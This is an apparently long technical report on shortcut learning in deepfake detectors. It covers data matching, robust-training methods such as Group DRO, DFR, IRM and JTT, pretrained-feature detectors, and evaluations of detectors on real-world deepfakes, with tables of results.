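3. **Match the compression.** Save each fake once as a JPEG, at a quality drawn at random from the photographs' values. *Check:* rank the files by quality. With 5,000 photographs and 8,000 fakes, the AUC should be within about one point of 50%.
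4. **Match the size.** Cut a random square of 384 × 384 pixels from every image without resizing, and store it without further compression. JPEG works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and random cuts make the position of the block grid equally variable in both classes. *Check:* train a small classifier on thumbnails of 16 × 16 pixels, which are too small to hold fine generation traces. It will probably beat chance, because a cut from a large photograph shows a fragment of a scene and a cut from a fake shows most of one.
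5. **Make new fakes from the photographs.** Put the old fakes aside and pass each photograph's square through the autoencoder. *Check:* the thumbnail classifier, retrained on the new pairs, should fall to about 50%. Then measure fine detail and the strength of the JPEG block pattern. Both may now separate the classes, because the autoencoder restores detail and blurs the blocks. The format shortcut has then returned, although every file has the same format.
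6. **Match the fine detail.** Apply steps 2 and 3 of DDA, which also copy part of the block pattern from the photograph. *Check:* repeat both measurements. If the block pattern still predicts the label, compress both members of each pair at the same random quality.
7. **Train on pairs.** Put each photograph and its fake in the same batch, with the same random crop and compression. *Check:* on held-back pairs, the detector should do clearly better than chance. If it doesn't, the matching has removed too much or the network is too weak. Then compress uncompressed photographs and fakes and look at the score shifts, which should not push both classes towards the same label.

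The developer can now test the detector on the 2,000 old fakes held back in step 1, which came from the full generator, not from reconstruction. After steps 2 to 4, these fakes match the held-back photographs in compression and size, though still not in subject. If the detector does well on held-back pairs but misses these fakes, it has learned a trace of reconstruction that generated pictures don't share. If it detects them, the developer can next test it on fakes from a generator with a different decoder, or from a GAN.

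## Training methods and pretrained models that lean less on shortcuts

A developer who can't match the data, because the original files are gone or the generator is unavailable, can still change how the classifier trains or which pretrained model it starts from. The choice of training method depends on what the developer already knows about the shortcut cue.

### When somebody has labelled the cue

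If a developer has recorded which training images carry a watermark, the simplest method is to give each group, meaning each combination of label and cue, the same total weight in the loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network can still fail on new examples from the rare groups because it memorises the ones in the training set.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is

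min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L<sub>g</sub> is the average loss on group g. Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the usual algorithm shifts attention gradually:

1. Start with the same weight q<sub>g</sub> for every group.
2. Compute each group's average loss on the current batch.
3. Multiply each q<sub>g</sub> by exp(ηL<sub>g</sub>), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
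4. Change the network to lower Σ<sub>g</sub> q<sub>g</sub>L<sub>g</sub>, then return to step 2.

With η = 0.1 and two groups whose losses are 0.1 and 2, the first round moves the weights from 50% each to 45% and 55%. But once a network has memorised a rare group, its loss on that group is low and the group's weight stops growing, even if the network still mislabels new members of the group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong weight decay and early stopping, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n<sub>g</sub> to the loss of a group with n<sub>g</sub> examples. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392, which keeps training focused on the smaller group.

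Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer:

1. Train the network normally on all the data.
2. Take the same number of examples from each group, preferably ones that the network has not trained on.
3. Freeze every layer except the last.
4. Retrain the last layer on the balanced examples.

DFR assumes that the frozen layers already detect the legitimate cue and that the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight. If the shortcut kept the network from learning that cue at all, the last layer has no better feature to use.

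Group DRO needs the cue labelled for every training example, while DFR needs it labelled only for the balanced examples. Other methods estimate most of the cue labels from a small labelled sample. Ye and colleagues describe one, Spread Spurious Attribute, which then minimises the worst-case loss over the estimated groups.

### When the data come from several environments

A developer may not know the cue but may know that the data came from several places. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses such sources, which it calls environments, on the assumption that a legitimate cue means the same thing in all of them. It looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best one for every environment. The practical version minimises

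Σ<sub>e</sub> [R<sub>e</sub>(f) + λ(dR<sub>e</sub>(sf)/ds)<sup>2</sup>], with the derivative taken at s = 1,

where R<sub>e</sub>(f) is the average loss of the score f in environment e. The second term is large if multiplying all the scores by some factor s would reduce the loss there. Training then takes three steps: divide the data by environment, compute both terms for each environment, and lower their sum.

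In the earlier example of a watermark and a generation trace, suppose that one company's fakes carry the watermark 95% of the time and another's 70% of the time, while 1% of real clips carry it in both environments. A missing mark then has a log-likelihood ratio of −2.99 in the first environment and −1.19 in the second. The trace is as reliable as before in both environments, so its ratio is still ±1.39. No single set of weights for the mark is best in both environments, so IRM favours the trace. If both companies marked 95% of their fakes, IRM would not reject the mark. The penalty is also weaker than the ideal, because it only checks whether rescaling the whole score would help, and a score that uses the mark can sometimes pass that check.

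Each environment must contain both real and fake items, so a folder of photographs from one website and a folder of fakes from another don't count as two environments. Ye and colleagues also list EIIL, a method that tries to infer environments when nobody has labelled them.

### When the developer knows neither

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model's errors to find examples that contradict the shortcut:

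1. Train a deliberately weak model, for example by stopping early.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from scratch, giving those examples extra weight.

The extra weight is hard to choose. If the watermark detector from the first section were the weak model, it would make 138 errors, 110 of them on unmarked fakes or marked real images. The table shows how often the mark appears in the weighted training data.

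| Weight of each error | Share of fakes with the mark | Share of real images with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain training) | 90% | 5% |
| 10 | 57% | 27% |
| 20 | 43% | 38% |
| 50 | 28% | 52% |

A weight of 20 nearly removes the correlation, but a weight of 50 reverses it, and the second model could learn to associate the mark with real images. The developer needs some test images with the cue labelled to choose a good weight, but JTT was meant to avoid the need for such labels. Mislabelled examples also tend to be among the first model's errors, so they get extra weight when the second model is trained.

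### Results on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The researchers reported a large improvement in worst-group accuracy, and Waterbirds then became a standard benchmark for these methods.

Ahsan and colleagues compared their sparse-autoencoder method with DFR and with simple balancing, which trains on a subset with the same number of pictures from each group. They varied how many pictures per group had background labels. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

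| Method | ResNet-50, 25 labels | ResNet-50, 200 labels | AlexNet, 25 labels | AlexNet, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.7% / 67.9% | 82.7% / 67.9% | 66.8% / 20.2% | 66.8% / 20.2% |
| Simple balancing | 74.0% / 59.0% | 84.2% / 76.2% | 63.7% / 53.1% | 76.2% / 72.1% |
| DFR | 88.1% / 78.4% | 88.3% / 83.4% | 68.7% / 58.4% | 75.3% / 57.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 90.8% / 83.3% | 91.0% / 83.6% | 70.5% / 41.2% | 72.4% / 50.3% |

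Simple balancing is competitive when there are enough labels. With 200 labels per group, it gave AlexNet the best worst-group accuracy, 15 points above DFR. With 25 per group, the balanced subset has only 100 pictures, and ResNet-50 did worse than with plain training. Each test group had only 100 pictures, so a worst-group accuracy of 83% is uncertain by about 7 points either way. The 0.2-point difference between DFR and the sparse autoencoder on ResNet-50 is therefore too small to show that either is better.

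The choice of network affected worst-group accuracy more than most of the methods did. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but with plain training, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was almost 48 points higher than AlexNet's. The best method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on this measure by another 16 points.

### With eight examples in each rare group

Delzer and Bender argue that earlier tests made the problem too easy because developers tuned their methods on validation sets with many rare examples, which few people with a biased dataset have. They therefore cut each of four image datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images, with 8 training and 2 validation images in each rare group. They also used a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, which was already small, and kept its natural imbalance.

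They tested Group DRO, DFR and three methods that build on explanations of the classifier. The first two of these find a direction v in the network's features that corresponds to the cue:

- P-ClArC removes the cue from the features. It replaces the features a with a − v(v · (a − z)), where v has length 1 and z is the average for items without the cue.
- RR-ClArC leaves the features alone and adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared effect on the classifier's output of a small move along v.
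- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each picture until the classifier changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.

The averages below cover all nine versions of the five datasets, with correct group labels for the methods that use them.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
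|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

This ranking depends heavily on the set-up. CFKD's "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data for the same task, so a developer who had it would already have an unbiased classifier. The result shows the value of an unbiased judge more than the value of the algorithm. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Even with this expert, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% on one version of a cancer dataset. CFKD is also a poor fit for deepfakes, because human experts often can't see generation traces and so can't judge whether an edit has removed them.

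On most datasets, DFR retrained the last layer on 32 pictures that the network had already memorised, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicle dataset, which supplied 93 pictures per group, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO also started from the biased network, whereas developers normally use it to train a new one.

Validation scores can be a poor guide for tuning when a group is rare. With two validation pictures in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that classifies a quarter of such pictures correctly has a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right, so if 50 settings each produce a model of that quality, about three should score 100% on the group by chance. Delzer and Bender concluded that choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random for RR-ClArC on the follicle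 data, using group labels found by clustering heat maps.

### What one-cue benchmarks miss

Waterbirds and similar benchmarks have one known cue with two values, and their scores measure reliance on only that cue, though the datasets contain others. When Delzer and Bender clustered heat maps for a classifier of hair colour, the pictures often separated by background colour rather than by gender, the cue under study. In tissue images from two hospitals, the clusters separated out pictures with a black bar across part of the image. Worst-group accuracy for gender or hospital would not show whether a method had removed a dependence on background colour or the black bar. Some of CelebA's labels for facial attributes are also wrong or inconsistent.

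A method that suppresses a known cue can make a classifier rely more on an unknown one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that a network trained to rely less on texture relied more on the Chinese text on cartons than an ordinary network did.

Group weights can cause the same thing. In the first section's collection of 900 marked and 100 unmarked fakes, suppose that all the unmarked fakes come from one program that saves WebP files, and that nothing else in the collection is WebP. A rule that calls WebP files fake and everything else real gets 55% of the original collection right. After the four groups are weighted equally, unmarked fakes make up half of the fake class, and the rule's weighted accuracy rises to 75%. The weights remove the mark's link with the label but make the file format a much better predictor of it, so the classifier is more likely to learn the format. It would then score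 very well on unmarked fakes in a test from the same sources, because those are all WebP files too.

Delzer and Bender cite several independent comparisons with mixed results. In some, plain training matched or beat methods designed to prevent shortcuts. A developer should therefore compare any of these methods with plain training and with simple balancing, then repeat the intervention tests for other cues as well as the one the method targeted.

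### Frozen features from large pretrained models

Another approach is to freeze a large pretrained model and train only a small classifier on its features. This became popular in fake-image detection after Ojha and colleagues (2023) found that a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features generalised better than networks trained end to end. Their detector, UnivFD, is one of the six in the BIAS-ID tests. Freezing the model limits how far training can reshape its features to fit a few generators.

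Training only the last layer of a pretrained model does not stop that layer from using a spurious cue that the features already contain. The BIAS-ID detectors that learned to treat compression as a sign of "real" or "fake" were CLIP with one trained layer. A detector built on CLIP could also rely on subject matter. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) plotted CLIP's features for real and generated pictures and found that they grouped by what the pictures showed, not by whether they were real.

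UnivFD also performs poorly on newer fakes. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran published detectors on 24 test sets. UnivFD's average AUC was 76.0% on standard benchmarks, but 49.6% on images mostly from the web and 43.5% on images from recent generators. SimplicityPrevails, which puts a linear classifier on the newer DINOv3, scored 97.6%, 97.2% and 87.2% on the same three groups. Its developers attribute the success of models like DINOv3 to the many generated images in their pretraining data.

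Without training a classifier, Xu and colleagues also compared pretrained models that, like CLIP, match pictures with sentences. They subtracted each model's vector for "a real image" from its vector for "an AI-generated image" and scored each picture by how far it lay in the resulting direction. The average AUC was 55.7% with CLIP, 93.5% with the newer MoE-ViE and 95.7% with PE-Core, which is also newer. The newer models evidently learned something about generated images during pretraining. However, their pretraining data may have included some of the public test pictures, which would inflate the scores.

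The newer models also associate spurious features with AI-generated images. In MoE-ViE, real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and documents scored between 0.8 and 3.6 standard deviations closer to "AI-generated" than real photographs did, likely because generated images on the web include more paintings and illustrations. Pretraining on more data can therefore replace a shortcut from a small training set with one from the web, and an ordinary test on photographs would not reveal the new shortcut.

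### Adversarial training and noise

Two recent methods try to control which cues a detector takes from a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues use adversarial training, in which one network learns to find unwanted information in the features and another learns to remove it:

1. Pass pictures through CLIP and a small network to get features.
2. Train a "bias network" to recognise from these features which generator made a picture and what kind of content it has.
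3. Freeze the bias network. Train the feature network and the real-or-fake classifier to separate the two classes while making the bias network's predictions uninformative.
4. Repeat, updating the bias network three times for each update of the features.

Step 3 uses three penalties. The first pushes the bias network towards giving every generator the same probability, the second makes the features of all fakes similar, and the third penalises features that point to the correct generator.

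Trained on pictures from two GANs and tested on 15 kinds of fakes, the detector had an average accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 87.1% for Effort, the best competitor, and 76.4% for UnivFD. On the seven diffusion models in the test, none of which it had trained on, it averaged 87.4% against Effort's 85.4%. When it was trained on pictures from two diffusion models instead, it reached 90.8%, compared with 88.6% for the best competitor.

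These comparisons test new generators but not format or size. The method could even strengthen such a confound. If every fake in the training set is a PNG file, the format does not help the bias network tell generators apart, so training does not push the network to learn it. Meanwhile, the second penalty favors any feature that all fakes share, including traces of a common file format.

In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) add noise to a detector's features during training. They observed that a detector's training loss dropped to about 0.2 within 100 steps, which they interpret as the network learning shortcuts. Small random noise kept the loss at about 0.3 but sometimes made training unstable, so their method, PiND, trains a second network to produce the noise. This network sets the mean and spread for each picture, using the picture's features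 and a text description of its label, and is trained to make the detector's task easier. They report gains of up to 8.0 points in average accuracy over earlier methods.

The random noise is a useful control because it separates the benefit of learned noise from the benefit of noise in general. The shortcut explanation is less certain, since the loss would also fall quickly if the pretrained features already separated real from fake images using valid cues. Noise of a given size also disturbs a faint cue more than a strong one, so it could hide generation traces before it hides a difference in format. And because the noise network receives the label, the noise could reveal the label during training, even though it is meant to discourage shortcuts. Compressing both real and fake test images and measuring how their scores shift would show more directly whether PiND relies less on shortcuts.

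### Detection without training on fakes

SaySee, a detector by Xu and colleagues, does not train on generated images. It starts from the direction between the two sentences and corrects the spurious parts of that direction in two ways.

The first part, Say, handles cues that words can describe. It compares pairs of descriptions that share an image type and subject, so the difference within a pair can't come from either. For example, one pair describes "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and a painting of an animal by a human artist. Averaging the differences over 50 combinations of type and subject gives the direction w.

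The second part, See, handles cues that words describe badly, such as compression. It saves the same real photographs in 133 combinations of size and format and measures how far each combination shifts the score. It also measures shifts for types of image and subjects. For a new picture with features z, the score is

s = z · w − Σ<sub>f</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>f</sub>(k | z) o<sub>f,k</sub>,

where f is a family of conditions (format, type or subject), o<sub>f,k</sub> is the shift for condition k, and p<sub>f</sub>(k | z) is the estimated probability that the picture has this condition. If a picture scores 1.2 and the model gives a 75% chance that it has a format worth +0.8 and a 25% chance of one worth nothing, See subtracts 0.6.

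Xu and colleagues controlled for image format, which most detection papers do not do. They took 150 real and 150 generated pictures from each of the 24 collections and made four versions of each picture: unchanged, JPEG, WebP, and a simulation of three reposts on social media. They then tested all 16 pairings of a version of the real pictures with a version of the generated ones. The "format gap" is the average change in AUC when the two classes swap versions, and a detector that ignores format would have a gap near zero. CuRe and GAPL are two other recently published detectors.

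| Detector | Average AUC | Format gap, in points | AUC on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 49.7% | 14.9 | 34.6% |
| GAPL | 77.6% | 26.4 | 45.7% |
| B-Free | 80.4% | 7.6 | 70.9% |
| DDA | 84.1% | 6.9 | 75.7% |
| SimplicityPrevails | 92.1% | 3.0 | 88.6% |
| CuRe | 91.9% | 0.6 | 91.1% |
| SaySee with MoE-ViE | 97.2% | 2.5 | 94.6% |

GAPL averaged 98.4% on the standard benchmarks but did worse than chance on its worst combination. B-Free and DDA, which were trained on matched pairs, have a smaller gap between average and worst results, though some other detectors have a smaller gap still. The detectors also use different pretrained models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of matching.

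SaySee averaged 98.2% on the original collections. A linear classifier on the same MoE-ViE features, trained on about 320,000 GenImage pictures, averaged 95.2%, so most of the advantage over older detectors comes from the pretrained model. When Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately with MoE-ViE, the two plain sentences scored 93.5%, Say alone 98.0%, and Say and See together 98.2%. See helped most on the worst format combination, raising the AUC from 90.0% to 94.6%.

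SaySee still uses some fakes, because Xu and colleagues chose its threshold with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures, though AUC does not depend on the threshold. That threshold does not suit every source. On MLLMGenSet, the AUC was 87.5% but balanced accuracy was only 58.8%. SaySee also measures the effect of image formats only on real pictures, but WebP shifts the scores of fakes by a different amount. The larger limit is that SaySee can detect only what the pretrained model has learned, and a developer can't easily check which generators that includes.

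### Choosing a method

| What the developer has | First method to try | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cue labels and hundreds of examples per group | Simple balancing or DFR | A second cue separates the balanced groups |
| Cue labels throughout but small rare groups | Group DRO with strong regularisation | The network memorises the rare examples |
| Several sources, each with real and fake items | IRM | The cue has the same link with the label in every source |
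| No labels, but some examples that contradict the shortcut | JTT | The first model's errors have other causes |
| Little training data, or fakes from one generator | A recent pretrained model, left frozen | Its features contain the confound, or it has not learned the generator's traces |

If every fake has the cue and no real item does, the first four methods have no exceptions to learn from, and nothing in the data trains a frozen model's last layer to rely on the right cue instead. When the cue is a watermark or a file format, a developer can create exceptions by adding the watermark to some real items or re-saving some files in another format, and should do so before trying a more complicated training method.

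More labelled data also helps when rare examples are scarce. On the skin-cancer images that Ahsan and colleagues used, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 33.5%. It fell to 20.6% after DFR with 25 labelled images per group, but rose to 73.0% with 200 per group.

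## Judging a detector on material it was not built for

Testers use four kinds of material, and each can expose different faults. Testing on a held-back part of the training collection can reveal that a detector has memorised examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut.

Testing a detector on fakes from an unseen generator shows whether the cues it relies on also work for other generators. But the real items and the processing usually stay the same, so those cues may still be confounds, as silence was in ASVspoof 2019.

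Switching to a different data set also changes the real items, the subjects and the processing. Two collections can still share a cue, as FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M share their opening silence, or they can pose different tasks. *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video detectors on two collections of faces and two of general scenes. DeMamba had an AUC of 93.7% on GenVideo, a general collection that DeMamba's developers built, and 51.8% on DFD, which shows actors with altered faces. D3's AUC fell from 94.4% on GenVideo to 49.0% on Celeb-DF. D3 needs no training, so a learned shortcut can't explain its drop. D3 examines motion, and a face swap probably leaves most of the original video's motion intact.

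Material collected from circulation is closest to what a newsroom or a website receives. However, it differs from the training data in many ways at once, and someone has to work out the labels afterwards.

### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Some items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service run by a non-profit, and some from posts that Community Notes had flagged on X, so people had already found the items suspicious.

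A team of seven traced the items to their sources, looked for signs of generation, and dropped any they could not label, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. When the team's leader checked a tenth of the labels, disagreement ranged from 6.6% for video to 9% for images, but direct conflicts between "real" and "fake" never exceeded 2.1%. If the source did not establish whether a recording was real or fake, the team labelled it fake only when it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. This rule favours commercial audio detectors in the results.

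The table gives AUCs for nine open-source detectors. For the last column, Chandra and colleagues trained each detector further on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest.

| Detector | Medium | Original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 96% | 63% | 82% |
| FTCN | Video | 87% | 50% | 71% |
| Styleflow | Video | 95% | 51% | 56% |
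| AASIST | Audio | 100% | 43% | 91% |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 99% | 53% | 88% |
| P3 | Audio | 100% | 58% | 92% |
| UnivFD | Image | 94% | 56% | 56% |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 99% | 52% | 56% |
| NPR | Image | 98% | 53% | 73% |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative drops, which understate the loss. A detector whose AUC falls by half, from 100% to 50%, can no longer tell real from fake. The video figures in the table give an average drop of about 41%, not the reported 50%.

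Chandra and colleagues conjecture that the detectors had relied on correlations in academic data that are absent from recent real-world material. They did not test this by changing a cue, and their error analysis suggests other causes as well. GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Further training that included other such videos reduced the difference to 5.4%, so unfamiliar generators were probably part of the problem.

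Even after training, background music lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by 17.9% and made them miss many more fakes. The detectors were also 35.4% less accurate on silent clips, which gave them no speech to judge. The data included such clips because Chandra and colleagues had cut the recordings into four-second pieces, some of which contained no speech.

The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The vendors had partnered with TrueMedia.org but did not see the test data.

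### A better-tuned baseline

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, showed that some of the poor image results came from poor tuning. UnivFD, a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network, had reached only 63% accuracy after Chandra's further training, while always answering "fake" would score 61%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung returned to the idea behind UnivFD, and their best versions reached 81%.

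One pretrained network's accuracy on the validation images ranged from 60.7% to 84.6%, depending only on the learning rate and how it changed during training.

But the 81% comes from training and testing on the same benchmark. Castaneda and colleagues trained and tuned their detectors on 1,161 of its images and tested them on the other 789. Their result explains why further training had helped so little in the original study. It can't explain why unmodified detectors failed, or show how the new detectors would do on images from another year or service. It also doesn't make them equal to the best commercial detector, which scored 82% without training on the benchmark. With 789 test images, the margin of error is almost 3 points either way.

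Castaneda and colleagues also got better results by retraining the whole network than by freezing it. But their test included no new sources, which is where freezing is supposed to help a detector.

### Evaluations from 2026

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) later report slightly better results on the same benchmark for the product of BitMind, the company they work for. Its AUC was 91.5% on the images and 82.2% on the videos, compared with 90% and 79% for the best commercial detectors in the original study. However, those detectors were versions from December 2024, while BitMind's was from April 2026, when the fakes of 2024 were no longer new.

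BitMind builds its detectors on the winners of an open competition. Some participants supply newly generated material and others submit detectors, which the competition scores partly on public benchmarks. Public test sets can therefore influence which detector wins, even if nobody trains on them. Miyachi and Uys also report that their detector catches only 24% of fake videos when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of real ones.

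Detectors that nobody has updated still do badly. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) describes a test of twelve such detectors on 10,000 images from the NTIRE 2026 benchmark. Their AUCs ranged from 42% to 62%, and none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes at a 5% false positive rate.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) names the commercial products it tested, which is rare. The researchers, academics in Portugal and India, gave 36 detectors and general-purpose models the same 100 images, which were chosen to be difficult and included 79 fakes. The results for the five commercial services use a threshold of 0.5.

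| Service | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 97.9% | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 92.3% | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 90.0% | 30.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 89.0% | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 70.2% | 25.3% | 0 of 21 |

TruthScan and Hive ranked the images about as well as Reality Defender but caught less than half as many fakes, so a buyer who compared only AUCs would have missed the difference. Accuracy would have been no better a guide, since one open-source detector got 81 of the 100 images right by calling nearly everything fake, including 19 of the 21 real ones.

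The clean records on the 21 real images are weak evidence of low false positive rates. A service that wrongly flags 13% of real images in the long run would still clear all 21 about one time in 19.

### Which comparison separates the causes

A low score on new material can have several causes, and different comparisons test for them.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
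| Faulty installation or poor tuning | Repeat the published test, then tune again on the same training data | The published score does not come back, or better settings also help on the new material |
| Degraded files | Put the old test files, real and fake, through the new material's compression and resizing | The old files now score about as badly |
| New generators | Keep the real items and the processing, and use new fakes | More missed fakes |
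| Unfamiliar real material | Keep the fakes, and use new real items | More false positives |
| A shortcut | Change only the suspected cue, in both classes | Both classes' scores move towards the same label |

At a fixed threshold, the false positive rate depends only on the real items and the miss rate only on the fakes. Reporting the two rates separately shows whether a detector is failing on real items or on fakes, while AUC and EER combine the rates into a single number.

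*LAION-Mobile* includes the first comparison. Before using the new images, the researchers repeated earlier tests of three detectors, and 18 of 25 results came within 5 points of the published ones. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain those three detectors' results on the new images.

Degraded files alone can cause a large drop in a detector's performance. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 detectors on generated videos of people. Heavy compression lowered their average AUC by 8, 13 or 23 points, depending on the test set. On the set with the largest drop, seven of the best detectors lost 25 to 40 points, while three that were close to guessing before compression lost nothing. The best detector on clean files may therefore not be the best on a website that compresses videos heavily.

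The same kind of drop can also reveal a shortcut. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), researchers saved every test image as WebP and measured PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of flagged images that are fake against the share of fakes caught. Their own three detectors lost up to 27 points, while five public detectors changed by no more than 7. This suggests that the files still contained evidence and that the three had relied on the original format. The comparison is weak support, since the public detectors were much less accurate and had less accuracy to lose. Retraining provides better support, because one of the researchers' detectors reached 99.8% on the re-encoded images after training on a revised set. That would have been impossible if compression had destroyed the evidence.

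### Harder fakes or different ones

Speech researchers have tried to measure how much of the gap comes from fakes getting better. Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, first documented the gap with In-the-Wild, a dataset they built from recordings of 58 politicians and celebrities. They trained twelve kinds of detector on ASVspoof 2019. RawGAT-ST, the best of them on ASVspoof, had an EER of 1.2% there and 37.2% on In-the-Wild. Adding ASVspoof's evaluation recordings to the training data of another detector, RawNet2, did not help significantly (33.1% against 33.9%). Müller and colleagues suggested that researchers might have tailored their detectors too closely to one benchmark, but did not separate the possible causes.

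Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, did so by training detectors on the new material too. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on B. The gap between an old collection D and a new one D′ then splits into two parts:

E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)].

The first bracket is the "hardness" of the new collection, and the second is its "difference" from the old one. Suppose a detector trained on the old collection has an EER of 5% on that collection and 35% on the new one, and a detector trained on the new collection has an EER of 7% on the new one. Of the 30-point gap, 2 points (7 − 5) are hardness and 28 (35 − 7) are difference.

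The next table shows this split for four detectors in points of EER, with hardness listed first. All four started from ASVspoof 2019, and the researchers had trimmed the opening and closing silence from every recording. SSL-W2V2 and Whisper-DF build on large pretrained speech models.

| Test speech | LCNN | RawNet2 | SSL-W2V2 | Whisper-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, cut to 0.25 seconds | 13.4 / 4.2 | 30.4 / 3.0 | 11.8 / 11.2 | 8.4 / 16.6 |
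| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 7.2 / 13.4 | −0.6 / 15.9 | 0.6 / 11.2 | 0.8 / 9.9 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 1.7 / 25.0 | −2.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 14.0 | 0.1 / 15.1 |
| In-the-Wild | −1.5 / 79.7 | −6.4 / 47.0 | 0.1 / 30.2 | −0.5 / 31.9 |

Cutting the recordings to a quarter of a second made the task harder, as expected. On the new collections, almost all of the performance gap came from the recordings being different rather than harder. Müller and colleagues conclude that larger models may not close this gap. One of the five authors works for Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection.

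The method probably understates hardness. A detector trained on the new collection can learn that collection's own shortcuts, which makes the material look easy. The fakes in In-the-Wild, for example, are short pieces of 219 longer recordings. If pieces of one recording ended up in both the training and test sets, a detector could score well by recognising the recording. The difference part also includes every reason the old evidence stops working, whether the generator left new traces, a codec altered the sound or the original cue was spurious.

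LCNN's result on In-the-Wild does narrow this down. A gap of 78 points means its EER was far above 50%, so it was reliably wrong. A detector that finds no evidence can only guess, so one that does much worse than guessing must be responding to something that goes with "fake" in one collection and with "real" in the other. Five of the twelve image detectors in *LAION-Mobile* also scored clearly below chance. Silence is unlikely to be the cause in LCNN's case because of the trimming, but nobody has identified the property responsible.

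Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) found in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* that the real recordings account for much of the error. They kept the same fakes, from 164 synthesisers, and changed only the real speech. These are the average EERs of one detector, Wav2Vec-Conformer.

| Real speech | Average EER |
|---|---|
| VCTK, news sentences read aloud | 1% |
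| LibriSpeech, clean audiobook readings | 5% |
| AMI, meetings recorded with a distant microphone | 11% |
| FakeAVCeleb, celebrity interviews | 20% |
| AV-Deepfake1M, celebrity interviews | 22% |

The fakes are the same in every row, so differences in the fakes can't explain the rise from 1% to 22%. The detector was trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose real speech comes from VCTK, so it did best on real speech of that kind. Kwok and colleagues suggest that interviews are hard because people talk fast in noisy places. That can't be the whole reason, since a distant microphone in a meeting room also records plenty of noise. Both interview collections are soundtracks of online videos, so compression may matter too.

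Averaging over generators also hides failures. The same detector's EER was between 40% and 98% against the hardest synthesiser for each kind of real speech.

### What a false positive rate means when fakes are rare

The commercial speech detector had a false positive rate of 4% on real clips without a watermark and 13% on real clips with the PerTh watermark. If 100 of 10,000 uploads to a website are fake and a detector catches 99% of the fakes, it flags 99 of them. With a false positive rate of 4%, it also flags 396 of the 9,900 real uploads, so only 20% of its 495 flags are right. With a rate of 13%, it flags 1,287 real uploads, and only about 7% of its flags are right.

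In general, if a share π of the uploads is fake, the detector catches a share t of the fakes and f is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

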